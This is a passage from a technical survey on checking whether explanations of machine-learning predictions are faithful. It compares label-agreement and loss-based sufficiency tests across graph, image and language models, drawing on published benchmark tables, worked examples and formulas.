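To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers need to apply both checks to the same model's output for the same z. Few published studies do this. Two papers on hypergraph networks report the necessary numbers, although comparing the checks was not the purpose of either.

Su and colleagues ran five explainers on eight datasets, four artificial and four real. For each dataset, they trained one network, fed every explanation back to it, and scored the outputs by label agreement, KL divergence, total variation and cross-entropy. They added the last three measures because they considered the label check too easy to satisfy.

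On CoauthorDBLP, a real co-authorship network, the Gradient, Attention and HyperEX explainers each changed 1% of the labels, but their KL divergences were 0.03, 0.07 and 0.05. The KL ranking may not be meaningful, since total variation was 0.01 for all three and a few large failures could account for the differences.

Veglianti and colleagues used the same four measures on ten datasets. They compared HyperEX and SHypX, which keep the part of the hypergraph that matters for the prediction, with two versions of their own counterfactual method. NHP removes the explained node from individual hyperedges, and HP deletes whole hyperedges. To score NHP and HP on sufficiency, they fed the model only the removed part, so the test is the same as for a factual explanation.

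The two papers' tables contain 140 pairs of explainers tested on the same dataset. Label agreement and KL divergence rank 118 pairs in the same order and six in opposite orders. The other 16 are tied on at least one measure. Such high agreement isn't surprising, because many pairs match a strong explainer with a weak one. SHypX directly minimises KL divergence along with explanation size, which partly explains its good KL scores.

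The table shows some of the conflicts. The third column gives the share of cases in which the explanation changed the predicted class. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Dataset | Explainer | Classes changed | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-TreeCycle (Su and colleagues) | Attention | 26% | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| | Gradient | 29% | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| | HyperEX | 35% | 0.40 | 0.64 |
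| Citeseer (Veglianti and colleagues) | HyperEX | 13% | 0.23 | 1.53 |
| | NHP | 18% | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Pubmed (Veglianti and colleagues) | HP | 1% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| | SHypX | 2% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| House (Veglianti and colleagues) | HP | 2% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | SHypX | 4% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | HyperEX | 16% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | NHP | 16% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On H-TreeCycle, total variation and KL divergence rank these three explainers in opposite orders, and label agreement gives a third order, with Attention first. The choice between the two distances therefore affects the ranking here as much as the choice between label agreement and a distance.

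On Citeseer, HyperEX changed the predicted class in fewer cases than NHP but moved the output further on average. Total variation can't exceed 1 per case, so the 13% of cases that changed class can contribute at most 0.13 to HyperEX's average of 0.23. The remaining 0.10 or so must come from cases that kept their class, which the label check counts as complete successes. NHP's average of 0.18 could come entirely from cases that changed class.

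The pattern on Pubmed is the same but weaker. HP preserved the class in 99% of cases but moved 0.11 of the probability on average, compared with 0.03 for SHypX. The one-percentage-point gap in changed classes is too small to rely on, particularly since the paper omits standard deviations. The gap in total variation is more credible. Cross-entropy ranked each pair of methods the same way as KL divergence, at 2.39 for HyperEX against 0.93 for NHP on Citeseer, and 0.82 for HP against 0.27 for SHypX on Pubmed.

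House is the clearest example of tiny changes that flip the class. The dataset has two classes, and all four methods got a KL divergence of 0.00 and a cross-entropy of 0.69. A cross-entropy of about $\ln 2$ with almost no divergence means that the model's output was close to (0.50, 0.50) on the original input. HyperEX and NHP each changed the class in 16% of cases, even though all four methods reproduced the model nearly perfectly as measured by the distances.

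The paper's counterfactual scores for House confirm that the margins were small. When the model was given only what remained after HP's deletions, its predicted class changed in 52% of cases, but the mean total variation rounded to 0.00, so it was below 0.005. Changing the class requires a total variation of at least half the margin, so the margins in the cases that flipped must have averaged less than about 0.02. HP's 52% counts as a success for a counterfactual method, but in those cases the model barely favored one class over the other before the deletions.

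These tables contain only averages for node classification on hypergraphs, so they don't show how often the two checks disagreed on the same explanation. To show that, a study would have to report the losses separately for cases that kept their class and cases that didn't.

### When the altered input differs too

Many reported conflicts between faithfulness scores arise instead because the scores are computed on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues break each score into three parts, which helps separate the causes. Roughly, the comparison law determines which altered inputs to compare, the assessment determines how to score each comparison, and the aggregation determines how to combine the results. A conflict between label agreement and a loss comes from the assessment only if the other two parts are the same.

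The two hypergraph papers show why comparing a label score from one experiment with a KL score from another reveals nothing about the two checks. Both papers tested HyperEX on the citation dataset Cora, using the same measures. Its explanations changed 1% of the predicted classes in Su and colleagues' experiment, with a KL divergence of 0.03, but 25% in Veglianti and colleagues', with a divergence of 2.09. The two experiments used different networks, and their explanations kept different amounts of the input. On average, the explanations contained 92% of the structure around the node in the earlier experiment and about 10% in the later one.

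A mismatch can even occur within a single method. Veglianti and colleagues' search scales each connection by a weight between 0 and 1, then rounds the weights to decide which connections to delete. They found that the fractional weights sometimes changed the predicted class but the rounded weights did not. More generally, Di Mauro and colleagues point out that, with explainers of this kind, building an explanation involves choosing how to alter the model, and evaluating it involves making that choice again.

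In the best-known paper on conflicting scores for graphs, which is also mostly about altered inputs, Azzolin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics "are not interchangeable". They define an explanation's sufficiency as the average change in the model's output over a set of permitted changes to the rest of the graph. Metrics of this kind can differ in how they measure the change in output and in which changes to the graph they permit.

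The main proof varies only the permitted changes. An explanation can score perfectly under one set of changes even though the model puts some other graph containing the whole explanation in a different class. A second metric that always tests the explanation on that graph will give it a terrible score, although both metrics measure the output in the same way. Such a graph usually exists, because few explanations preserve the prediction in every possible graph that contains them.

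Their experiment also kept the output measure fixed, using the L1 distance (twice the total variation) to score three graph networks that produce their own explanations: LECI, GSAT and CIGA. In one version of the test, the researchers either replaced the part of each graph outside its explanation with the part outside another graph's explanation, or removed random edges. In the other, they only removed random edges. The table shows means and standard deviations over five training runs on Motif2, an artificial dataset. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

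| Test graphs | Network | Replace the rest or remove edges | Remove edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| Unlike training data | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

The winner changes in both halves of the table, but the leaders differ by no more than the spread between runs. On two other datasets, Motif-Size and CMNIST, switching which changes were permitted never altered the ranking. Some scores still moved a lot, such as CIGA's, which rose from 55 to 70 on unfamiliar Motif-Size graphs. The proof shows that the choice of permitted changes can matter enormously, but the experiment gives only modest evidence that it reorders real methods, and no evidence about labels versus losses.

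### Deletion tests and single-check benchmarks

The benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, which covers eight explainers, ten tasks and about two million explanations, comes closer to a direct comparison. The researchers delete or replace, one at a time, the features or edges that an explainer ranks highest. *Effective Compactness* is the number of edits needed to change the predicted class, up to 100. *Pertinence* is the share of steps at which the model's output is lower than after the same number of random edits. Both measures use the same sequence of altered inputs, but Effective Compactness depends on the predicted class and Pertinence on the size of the output.

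The researchers found no significant trade-off between the two measures. For features in node classification, Input×Gradient needed 25 edits on average and had a Pertinence of 0.94, while GraphMask needed 83 and scored 0.52. But the measures occasionally diverge. For edges in the same task, GNNExplainer and LRP, a method that traces a prediction back through the network's layers, both needed about 43 edits, yet GNNExplainer's Pertinence was 0.54, hardly better than random, and LRP's was 0.75.

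This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Pertinence covers only the steps up to the class change, so it isn't independent of Effective Compactness. Pertinence also records only whether the output fell below the random baseline, not how far below, so it isn't a loss in the sense used here. Most importantly, both measures remove the parts that the explainer ranks highest, so they test whether those parts are necessary for the prediction, not whether they are sufficient.

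Other benchmarks use only one of the checks. Kosan and colleagues compared seven factual explainers for graphs at different explanation sizes and measured sufficiency by label agreement alone. No explainer was best on every dataset. Because they didn't measure a loss, we can't tell whether a loss-based check would have ranked the explainers differently.

### Is label agreement the looser check?

Azzolin and colleagues compare output measures in theory, though not in their experiment. They rank the distance between all the class probabilities as the strictest measure, a change in the predicted class's probability as intermediate, and a change in the predicted class as the loosest. They recommend the strictest when the order of the classes matters, for instance when a system gives a human expert a shortlist of likely answers. The intermediate measure is suitable when only the most likely prediction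 matters.

The ranking is right for perfect scores. If the distance between two outputs is zero, the predicted class and its probability must be the same in both. The reverse doesn't hold, because the class can stay the same while its probability changes, and that probability can stay the same while the distance is large. As an example of the second case, Azzolin and colleagues describe two outputs that agree on the predicted class's probability but have no classes with nonzero probability in common. This is impossible as stated, since the predicted class has nonzero probability in both, but the argument works if they share no other such class. Between (0.60, 0.40, 0) and (0.60, 0, 0.40), the KL divergence is infinite, although the predicted class and its probability are the same.

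Azzolin and colleagues also prove a result about two-class graph networks that are injective, meaning that any difference in the input produces a difference in the output. For such a network, any explanation smaller than the whole graph leaves out something that affects the probabilities, so only the whole graph can have a distance of zero and a perfect score for sufficiency. This makes a perfect explanation useless. They note that the result doesn't apply to the predicted class, because a change in confidence need not change the most likely answer. A small subgraph can therefore still have perfect label agreement.

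Label agreement isn't always the looser check when scores are imperfect, as nearly all are in practice. On House, a threshold that accepted any explanation with a total variation below 0.05 would probably have passed nearly everything, while about one in six of the explanations from HyperEX and NHP failed the label check.

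## Explanations that pass both checks and still mislead

Passing both checks doesn't show that the words, pixels or edges an explanation keeps were the reason for the model's decision. Readers usually conclude that they were, and in some well-studied cases that conclusion is wrong.

### Nonsense that keeps the class and the confidence

The classic examples for text come from input reduction, a procedure that shortens an input for as long as the prediction survives. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, ran it as follows:

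1. Estimate how much the probability of the predicted answer would fall without each word.
2. Delete the word that matters least.
3. Repeat until any further deletion would change the prediction.

Letting the search try several of the least important words at each step led to even shorter results. The remaining words should be the ones the model needs most, so the result looks like an ideal factual explanation.

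The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). Only the question was shortened, or in SNLI the second sentence. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The class is the same and the probability drop is −0.13, so "did" passes both checks.

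To test whether the shortened inputs made sense to people, the researchers gave crowd workers either the original or the shortened inputs. The inputs were shortened in a way that kept the model's predictions the same. The table shows the workers' accuracy in per cent (for SQuAD, an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers). The last two columns show the results after a remedy described below.

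| Task | Words left | People, original | People, reduced | Words left after remedy | People, reduced after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.9 | 51.9 |
| SNLI, follows | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 | 2.2 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 2.2 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 2.2 | 63.9 |

The word counts for SNLI are averages over all three classes. When workers had to choose between a reduced input and one of the same length made by deleting words at random, they chose each about equally often on most tasks.

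The result is a little less strange than it looks on these tasks, because the model still had the whole paragraph, the image or the first sentence. If the model would give the same answer to an empty question, the paragraph explains the answer and the word "did" contributes nothing. But Feng and colleagues got similar results on tasks with a single input, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

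"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" attributes this problem to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being confident about complete sentences but never teaches it to be unsure about fragments. In one example, the question asked where the Broncos, a football team, practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named both teams' practice sites. The first word removed was "Broncos". A person could then no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9 as more words were removed, even when only "Where did practice Super?" was left.

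As a remedy, they trained the model further to give the right answer on ordinary inputs and to be as uncertain as possible on reduced ones. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, and the reduced inputs became longer and mostly easier for people. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs instead did not have this effect. Even after the remedy, people did far worse on most reduced inputs than on the originals.

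Image classifiers behave in much the same way. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* reports tests on CIFAR-10 images with all but 5% of the pixels masked, which left about 51 of 1,024. A ResNet18 trained on ordinary images classified 94.8% of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. Its confidence in the predicted class was on average 0.016 higher on the fragments. Four people who tried to classify such fragments got 19.2% right. On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for a classifier to predict "pizza" showed mainly the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" showed sky.

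The researchers argue that the fragments contain real statistical patterns. New networks trained only on fragments reached 95.0% accuracy on fragments of unseen images, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. A weakness of this evidence is that a trained network chose the pixels to support its own prediction, so their positions could reveal the class, much as the shape of the removed region can in ROAR. A second ResNet18, trained on full images, classified only 25.8% of the first one's fragments correctly. The researchers infer that different networks rely on different patterns. Reduced text transferred better between models. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a different model, which made the same prediction for 81.3% of them.

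Two partial remedies for images make the model need more pixels. One averages several networks, so a fragment has to work on all of them. The other drops a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing. For ResNet18, this lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it on corrupted ones from 75.1% to 80.4%. A network trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny image changes designed to fool it) still accepted nonsense fragments.

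Some explanations that look like nonsense are faithful, so it would be a mistake to reject them all. If a model recognises traffic lights by the sky, a faithful explanation should show sky, and one that showed the lamp would be more misleading. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, a person looking at an odd explanation can't tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. The problem with "did" is different, because it shows how the model behaves on a fragment but gives little reason to think that the word mattered in the full question.

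### Newer models

Large recent image classifiers need even fewer pixels than older ones. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their tool, ReX, covers parts of the image, records which combinations keep the class, and splits those parts into smaller ones. It then ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank image until the original class returns.

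| Model | Share of pixels needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant (about a billion parameters) | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0% | 89.0% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 82.8% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 80.0% |

Kelly and colleagues think the smallest sets may be a sign of overfitting. But they mention earlier work in which sets from ReX nearly always lay inside or overlapped the region people had marked as the object, so a small set isn't necessarily meaningless. They ran no test with people. ReX also requires only that the model's top class stay the same, and the model has very low confidence on some of the sets, so those might fail a loss-based check.

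The size of such a set depends heavily on the search. The 2020 overinterpretation study found that Inception v3 needed only 9.1% of an image on average to stay at least 90% confident, even though this should take more pixels than merely keeping the top class. In that study, misclassified images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images had larger sets, by 2.6% of the image, so a small set does not reliably indicate that the prediction is wrong.

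*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a search that removed between 38% and 87% of the characters in a large language model's prompt, which contained worked examples, without changing the content of the output. The largest models tolerated the most removal. Much of the removed text may have been redundant, so the result doesn't show that the remainder was nonsense. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gives more direct evidence, because it used a search to find strings that look like noise to people but that several models could still respond to sensibly. Those strings were new text, however, not fragments of an input.

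However, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) found in *CAVEWOMAN* that recent models lose a lot of accuracy when a fixed rule deletes words from the question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 82.8% without function words such as "the" and "of", and to 41.5% when only nouns, verbs and numbers remained. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.6% to 77.0% and 38.7% under the same two rules. These results are compatible with input reduction, which searches for the few words that happen to preserve one answer instead of deleting the same kinds of words everywhere. They do suggest that the search is largely responsible for the most extreme examples. An explanation found by testing thousands of fragments therefore deserves more suspicion than one written down first and tested once.

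### One fill-in passes and others fail

ReX guarantees that the pixels it selects keep the class against one particular background. Many explainers guarantee no more than that. In the lending example, the same explanation passed when income was filled in with the median but failed with the mean. Averaging over many random fill-ins, or *completions*, gives a stronger check.

The simplest summary is the share of completions that keep the class. If $S$ is the set of kept features, $x_S$ their values and $D$ the distribution of the completions, it is

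$$\Pr_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid x_S)}\big[\hat{y}_z=\hat{y}_x\big].$$

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin call this share a rule's *precision* in Anchors, their 2018 method for explaining a prediction with an if-then rule, such as "if the card debt is above 8, the model refuses". Anchors searches for a rule whose precision exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.95, and that applies to as many inputs as possible. Researchers who study Bayesian networks, which represent the probabilistic links between variables, call it the *same-decision probability*, meaning the probability that a decision will stay the same once the missing values become known.

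The loss-based counterpart starts from the *expected prediction*, the average probability that the completions receive for the class predicted for x:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid x_S)}\big[f_{\hat{y}_x}(z)\big].$$

The tester can then compare this average with the model's output on x.

Suppose a two-class model refuses an applicant, and a tester draws ten completions for each of two explanations. With explanation P, nine completions have a refusal probability of 0.55 and one has 0.05. With explanation Q, six have 0.99 and four have 0.45.

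| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Same-decision probability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected prediction | 0.50 | 0.774 |
| Mean cross-entropy on the predicted class | 0.838 | 0.325 |

P is better if the claim is that the bank would still refuse, since it nearly always would, while Q is better if the claim is that the kept features are strong evidence for refusal on average. But Q's expected prediction doesn't show whether any completions change the class, because it would be the same if all ten had a refusal probability of 0.774 and none changed it. P's average of 0.50 makes refusal look as likely as not, although nine in ten completions lead to one. Anyone who drew just one completion would probably conclude that P always preserves the refusal.

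Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use completions to ask how many features an explanation needs. They start with a ranking of the features by importance, keep the top $k$, let the others vary, and average the loss. The *effective complexity* is the smallest $k$ that brings this average below a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$k^*=\min\Big\{k:\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{y}_x,f(z))\mid x_{M_k}\big]<\epsilon\Big\},$$

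where $M_k$ is the set of the top $k$ features. A low value means that a few features settle the prediction and the rest can change freely, which they describe as an explanation that is both simple and broad.

With zero-one loss, the average loss is one minus the same-decision probability, so P passes at a tolerance of 0.2 and Q fails. With cross-entropy and a tolerance of 0.5, Q passes and P fails. Keeping more features doesn't always lower the cross-entropy. In case B, the class of x has a probability of 0.51, so the cross-entropy with every feature kept is 0.673, which is above the tolerance. A smaller set can still pass if its completions get a much higher probability for that class. The result also depends on the ranking, since a poor one adds useless features before the ones that matter.

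### What many completions cost

An exact answer requires running the model on every possible completion. An explanation that leaves out 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 completions, and each further feature left out doubles the number. Some simple models allow shortcuts, but testers usually take a random sample of completions.

Sampling takes much less computation because the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of features. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that 738 independent draws are enough to estimate either the same-decision probability or the expected prediction to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Checking 100 explanations therefore takes 73,800 runs of the model, plus one for each x. The bound doesn't cover average cross-entropy because cross-entropy has no upper limit, and a rare completion with a huge loss can be missing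 from the sample.

A small sample can mislead even when every completion keeps the class. If all ten completions do, the true share could still be as low as 0.74 at the same level of confidence. Effective complexity takes more samples because the tester has to repeat the sampling for each $k$. Anchors has to compare many candidate rules, so it spends most of its samples on the ones that are hard to tell apart.

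Taking more samples does not remove the dependence on the distribution. In the lending example, the model refuses an applicant with a debt of 9 whenever the income is below 45. Suppose that 60% of all applicants earn less than that, but only 30% of those with a debt of 9 do, because people with larger debts tend to have larger incomes. An explanation that keeps only the debt then has a same-decision probability of exactly 0.6 if the tester draws incomes from all applicants, and exactly 0.3 if the tester draws them from applicants with the same debt.

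Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow both ways of sampling and describe the choice as "true to the model" or "true to the data". Independent draws show how the model responds to the kept features themselves, but they can produce impossible applicants. Draws that depend on the kept features look more realistic, but they can give a feature undeserved credit. Suppose a model uses only income and an explanation keeps only the postcode. If the tester fills in incomes typical of that postcode, most completions may keep the predicted class, and the explanation then passes even though the model doesn't use the postcode.

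### The same class for another reason

When the input is a graph, removing everything outside the explanation can create a new reason for the classifier to output the same class. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) study what they call *trivial explanations* in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. For a graph $G$ and a classifier $g$, a subgraph $R$ is a trivial explanation if $g(R)=g(G)$ and no smaller subgraph of $G$ gets the same class. Many graph explainers use a similar definition of a factual explanation.

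A classifier that accepts a graph only if every node has at least one edge will reject a graph of three nodes in which only the first two are joined, because the third is isolated. Yet any single node is a trivial explanation, because a node on its own has no edge and is also rejected. This includes the first node, which had an edge in the original graph and became isolated only because the test deleted its neighbour. If the classifier outputs only probabilities of 0 and 1, every loss also takes its best possible value.

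Trivial explanations can also fail to distinguish one classifier from another. Suppose a second classifier accepts any graph with at least one edge. Both it and the classifier above accept a triangle, and any one of the triangle's three edges is a trivial explanation for either classifier. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the two classifiers have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so even thousands of these explanations would not show which classifier produced them.

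A stricter definition separates the two. A *prime implicant* explanation is a smallest possible part of the graph that keeps the class in every subgraph between the explanation and the whole graph. On the triangle, a single edge meets this condition if the classifier requires just one edge. If the classifier requires every node to have an edge, a single edge fails, because adding the third node without its edges changes the class. The explanation then needs two edges to reach all three nodes. A prime implicant has a same-decision probability of 1 whenever the completions are subgraphs of this kind. These explanations take a lot of computation to find, because the number of subgraphs grows exponentially, and they can also be very large.

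The problem doesn't arise for every task. Azzolin and colleagues show that if the class depends only on whether a pattern, such as a certain group of atoms, is present, a trivial explanation for a positive case is also a prime implicant, because adding more of the molecule can't remove the pattern. They also show that several popular graph networks that explain their own predictions are in effect trained to produce trivial explanations, assuming perfect accuracy and a clean choice of edges.

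### Removing the explanation

Keeping only the explanation tests whether it is sufficient for the model's prediction. We can also test whether it is necessary by removing it and checking the prediction on the rest of the input, as fidelity+ does for graphs. In this test, a changed class or a large loss counts in the explanation's favour.

The two tests can give any combination of results. The table shows five simple models, all of which put x in the same class. x contains features A and B, and the explanation keeps only A. The last column is for the blank explanation.

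| What produces the class | Keep only A | Remove A | Keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | same class | changes | changes |
| either A or B | same class | same class | changes |
| A and B together | changes | changes | changes |
| B | changes | same class | changes |
| nothing, since it is the default class | same class | same class | same class |

A passes the keeping test in three of the five rows. It is the only reason for the prediction in the first row, one of two reasons in the second, and irrelevant in the last. Of these three rows, removing A changes the class only in the first. The class survives in the second because B is still there, and in the last because the model needs no evidence at all. A blank input distinguishes those two rows, since the model still predicts the class only in the last.

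The second row makes removal hard to interpret. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a recent default or a debt above 9, and an applicant has both. The default is enough for a refusal, but removing it doesn't change the decision. An explanation that mentions only the default correctly gives a sufficient reason, but it will mislead the applicant if she takes it as the only reason, settles the default and reapplies.

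Redundancy is also behind the result of Azzolin and colleagues that trivial explanations can have zero faithfulness. They use random changes to the graph and let $\Delta$ be 1 if a change alters the class and 0 otherwise. The scores are

$$\text{Suf}(R)=e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}\quad\text{(changing only what lies outside } R\text{)},$$

$$\text{Nec}(R)=1-e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}\quad\text{(changing only } R\text{)}.$$

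The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero whenever either score is zero.

Return to the triangle and the classifier that needs just one edge. The explanation is one edge:

1. Changing the other two edges never alters the class while the first is in place, so Suf is 1.
2. Removing the first edge leaves two others, so the class never changes and Nec is 0.
3. The harmonic mean of 1 and 0 is 0.

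The paper describes necessity (Nec) as reaching 1 when every change alters the class, but the printed formula gives only $1-1/e$, or about 0.63. For the same reason, sufficiency (Suf) can't fall below about 0.37. A perfect explanation would therefore have a faithfulness of about 0.77, and faithfulness can be zero only when necessity is zero.

Calling the single edge unfaithful seems harsh, since it is a complete and correct reason for the class. For this classifier, the only explanation with a nonzero necessity score contains every edge of the graph. If the graph has 1,000 edges, a reader would have to look at all of them, even though one is enough to determine the class. More generally, Azzolin and colleagues show that necessity is above zero only if the explanation overlaps with every prime implicant. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is irrelevant or that the input contains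 other evidence just as good, and a reader can't tell which from the faithfulness score alone.

A loss can sometimes detect that a feature matters even when removing it leaves the predicted class unchanged, because the probability still falls, whereas removing an irrelevant feature would not change it. Suppose a model starts from log-odds of −2, and features A and B each add 4. With both, the probability of the class is 0.998. Removing only A lowers it by 0.117, to 0.881, so the predicted class stays the same. Removing both lowers it to 0.119. The loss can't detect this if B has no effect on the model's output once A is present.

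Testers can also look for other parts of x that keep the class by themselves and then remove them together. If removing A or B alone does not change the class but removing both does, and each keeps the class by itself while a blank input does not, then either can substitute for the other. ReX can find several such sets in one image, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the set it ranks highest may not contain all the information relevant to the decision. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

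In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four models that take both text and images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without providing the images. Over six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described images they had never received. The experiment is both a keeping test for the text and a removal test for the image. It shows that the text is often enough for a correct answer, but not that the models ignore an image when they have one. The figure is also a ratio of two accuracies, so it doesn't show how often a model gave the same answer with and without the image.

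Multiple-choice questions give a clearer example of a model that can use a shortcut without depending on it. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed language models only the answer choices, without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) collected 820 questions designed to expose models that rely too heavily on the choices. They tested 12 models with both the question and the choices and found no sign of such reliance. A factual explanation that kept only the choices could therefore pass on many questions while giving the wrong reason for the model's answer to the full question.

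Comparing outputs can't fully settle what a model used when it had the full input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats comparing answers with and without the image as only a proxy, because the output alone doesn't reveal whether the model relied on the image. The paper therefore looks for signs of this reliance in the model's internal representations, which an outsider testing a bank's system won't have access to.

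## Applying the checks to language models

Label agreement compares predicted classes, but a language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The tester therefore has to decide which differences between two texts count as a change of prediction.

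### Three meanings of "the same prediction"

The simplest case is a task with a fixed set of label words. A prompt might end with "Decision:", and the tester compares only the probabilities of "refuse" and "approve" as the next token. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) scores answers in this way, by checking whether the correct token outranks a fixed set of alternatives. Nobody has to judge the meaning of a text, but the label words may hold very little of the probability, as in this invented example:

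| Next token | Probability on x | Probability on z |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| approve | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.96 |

"Refuse" is three times as probable as "approve" on both inputs. If the tester rescales the probabilities of these two label words to add up to one, the output is (0.75, 0.25) both times, so the explanation passes the label check and every distance is zero. But on z the model would almost certainly begin a sentence with "The", and the KL divergence over all three tokens is 2.08. The tester can detect this change by checking the total probability of the label words, which falls from 0.80 to 0.04.

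Short answers can also vary in wording. "Paris", "Paris, France" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the French capital, but an exact text comparison treats them as three different answers. Testers can ignore punctuation, accept a list of variants, or ask a person or another model whether two answers mean the same thing. Some researchers compare only the first token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for country names that span several tokens. If "South" is a single token, this comparison would miss a change from "South Korea" to "South Africa".

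A looser rule can also change what the check measures. In the Greater-Than task, a model completes a range of years. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts any two-digit ending that gives a year later than the starting year, so if the range starts in 1732, 45 and 90 both count as successes. This tests whether the model still does the task correctly rather than whether it still gives the same answer.

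For ordinary text, the label check tests whether the most probable token in the whole vocabulary stays the same. Vocabularies can exceed 150,000 tokens, many of which are near-synonyms. If "big" has a probability of 0.21 and "large" has 0.20, the margin is 0.01, and a total variation of just over 0.005 can change the top token without changing the meaning.

### Agreement when the model samples its answers

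Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can get different answers. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, two runs on the same input agree with probability

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68.$$

Even an exact copy of x would therefore have an expected agreement rate of 68%. Over 100 such cases, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 59% and 77% by chance.

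More generally, if $p_a(x)$ is the probability of answer $a$ on x, the expected agreement between x and z is

$$\sum_a p_a(x)\,p_a(z).$$

If z raises the probability of the first answer from 0.8 to 1, expected agreement rises to 80%, so z scores higher than an exact copy of x would. Running x twice gives a useful reference rate, but a score above that rate may mean only that z made the model more certain.

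Greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, removes the randomness of sampling. It can still produce different wordings of the same answer, because changing one early token affects everything that follows. Small numerical differences can also change the result when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) therefore compares both the leading token and the whole generated sequence when the same model runs on different vendors' hardware.

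Such differences arise even on one machine. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two standard ways of running the same model on the same text, with and without reusing stored intermediate results. The KL divergence between the outputs was about 0.001 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. A divergence of that size between x and z could therefore come from the computation alone.

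A tester who can only sample answers can reduce chance disagreement by sampling repeatedly. With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, taking the most common of 11 answers for each of two identical inputs raises their agreement from 68% to about 98%. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, agreement stays near 50% because the model barely favours either answer, so the tester learns more by comparing how often each answer occurs.

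The most direct remedy is to compute the answer's probability without generating anything. The tester takes the model's answer to x, appends it to z, and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The negative logarithm of the product is the predicted-class loss for the whole answer. This requires access to the probabilities, and the result still depends on the answer's wording. Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 on x and 0.2 on z, while "It's Paris" has 0.3 on x and 0.6 on z. The loss on "Paris" alone rises from 0.69 to 1.61, although the two wordings together have a probability of 0.8 on both inputs. Adding the probabilities of the wordings before taking the logarithm solves this, provided that the tester includes the common wordings.

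### Keeping the top-ranked words

In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) applies label agreement at many explanation sizes. The experiment, from a paper first published in 2025, compares single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases as explanations on sentence inference (SNLI) and claim checking (FEVER). Each pair links the two texts in the input.

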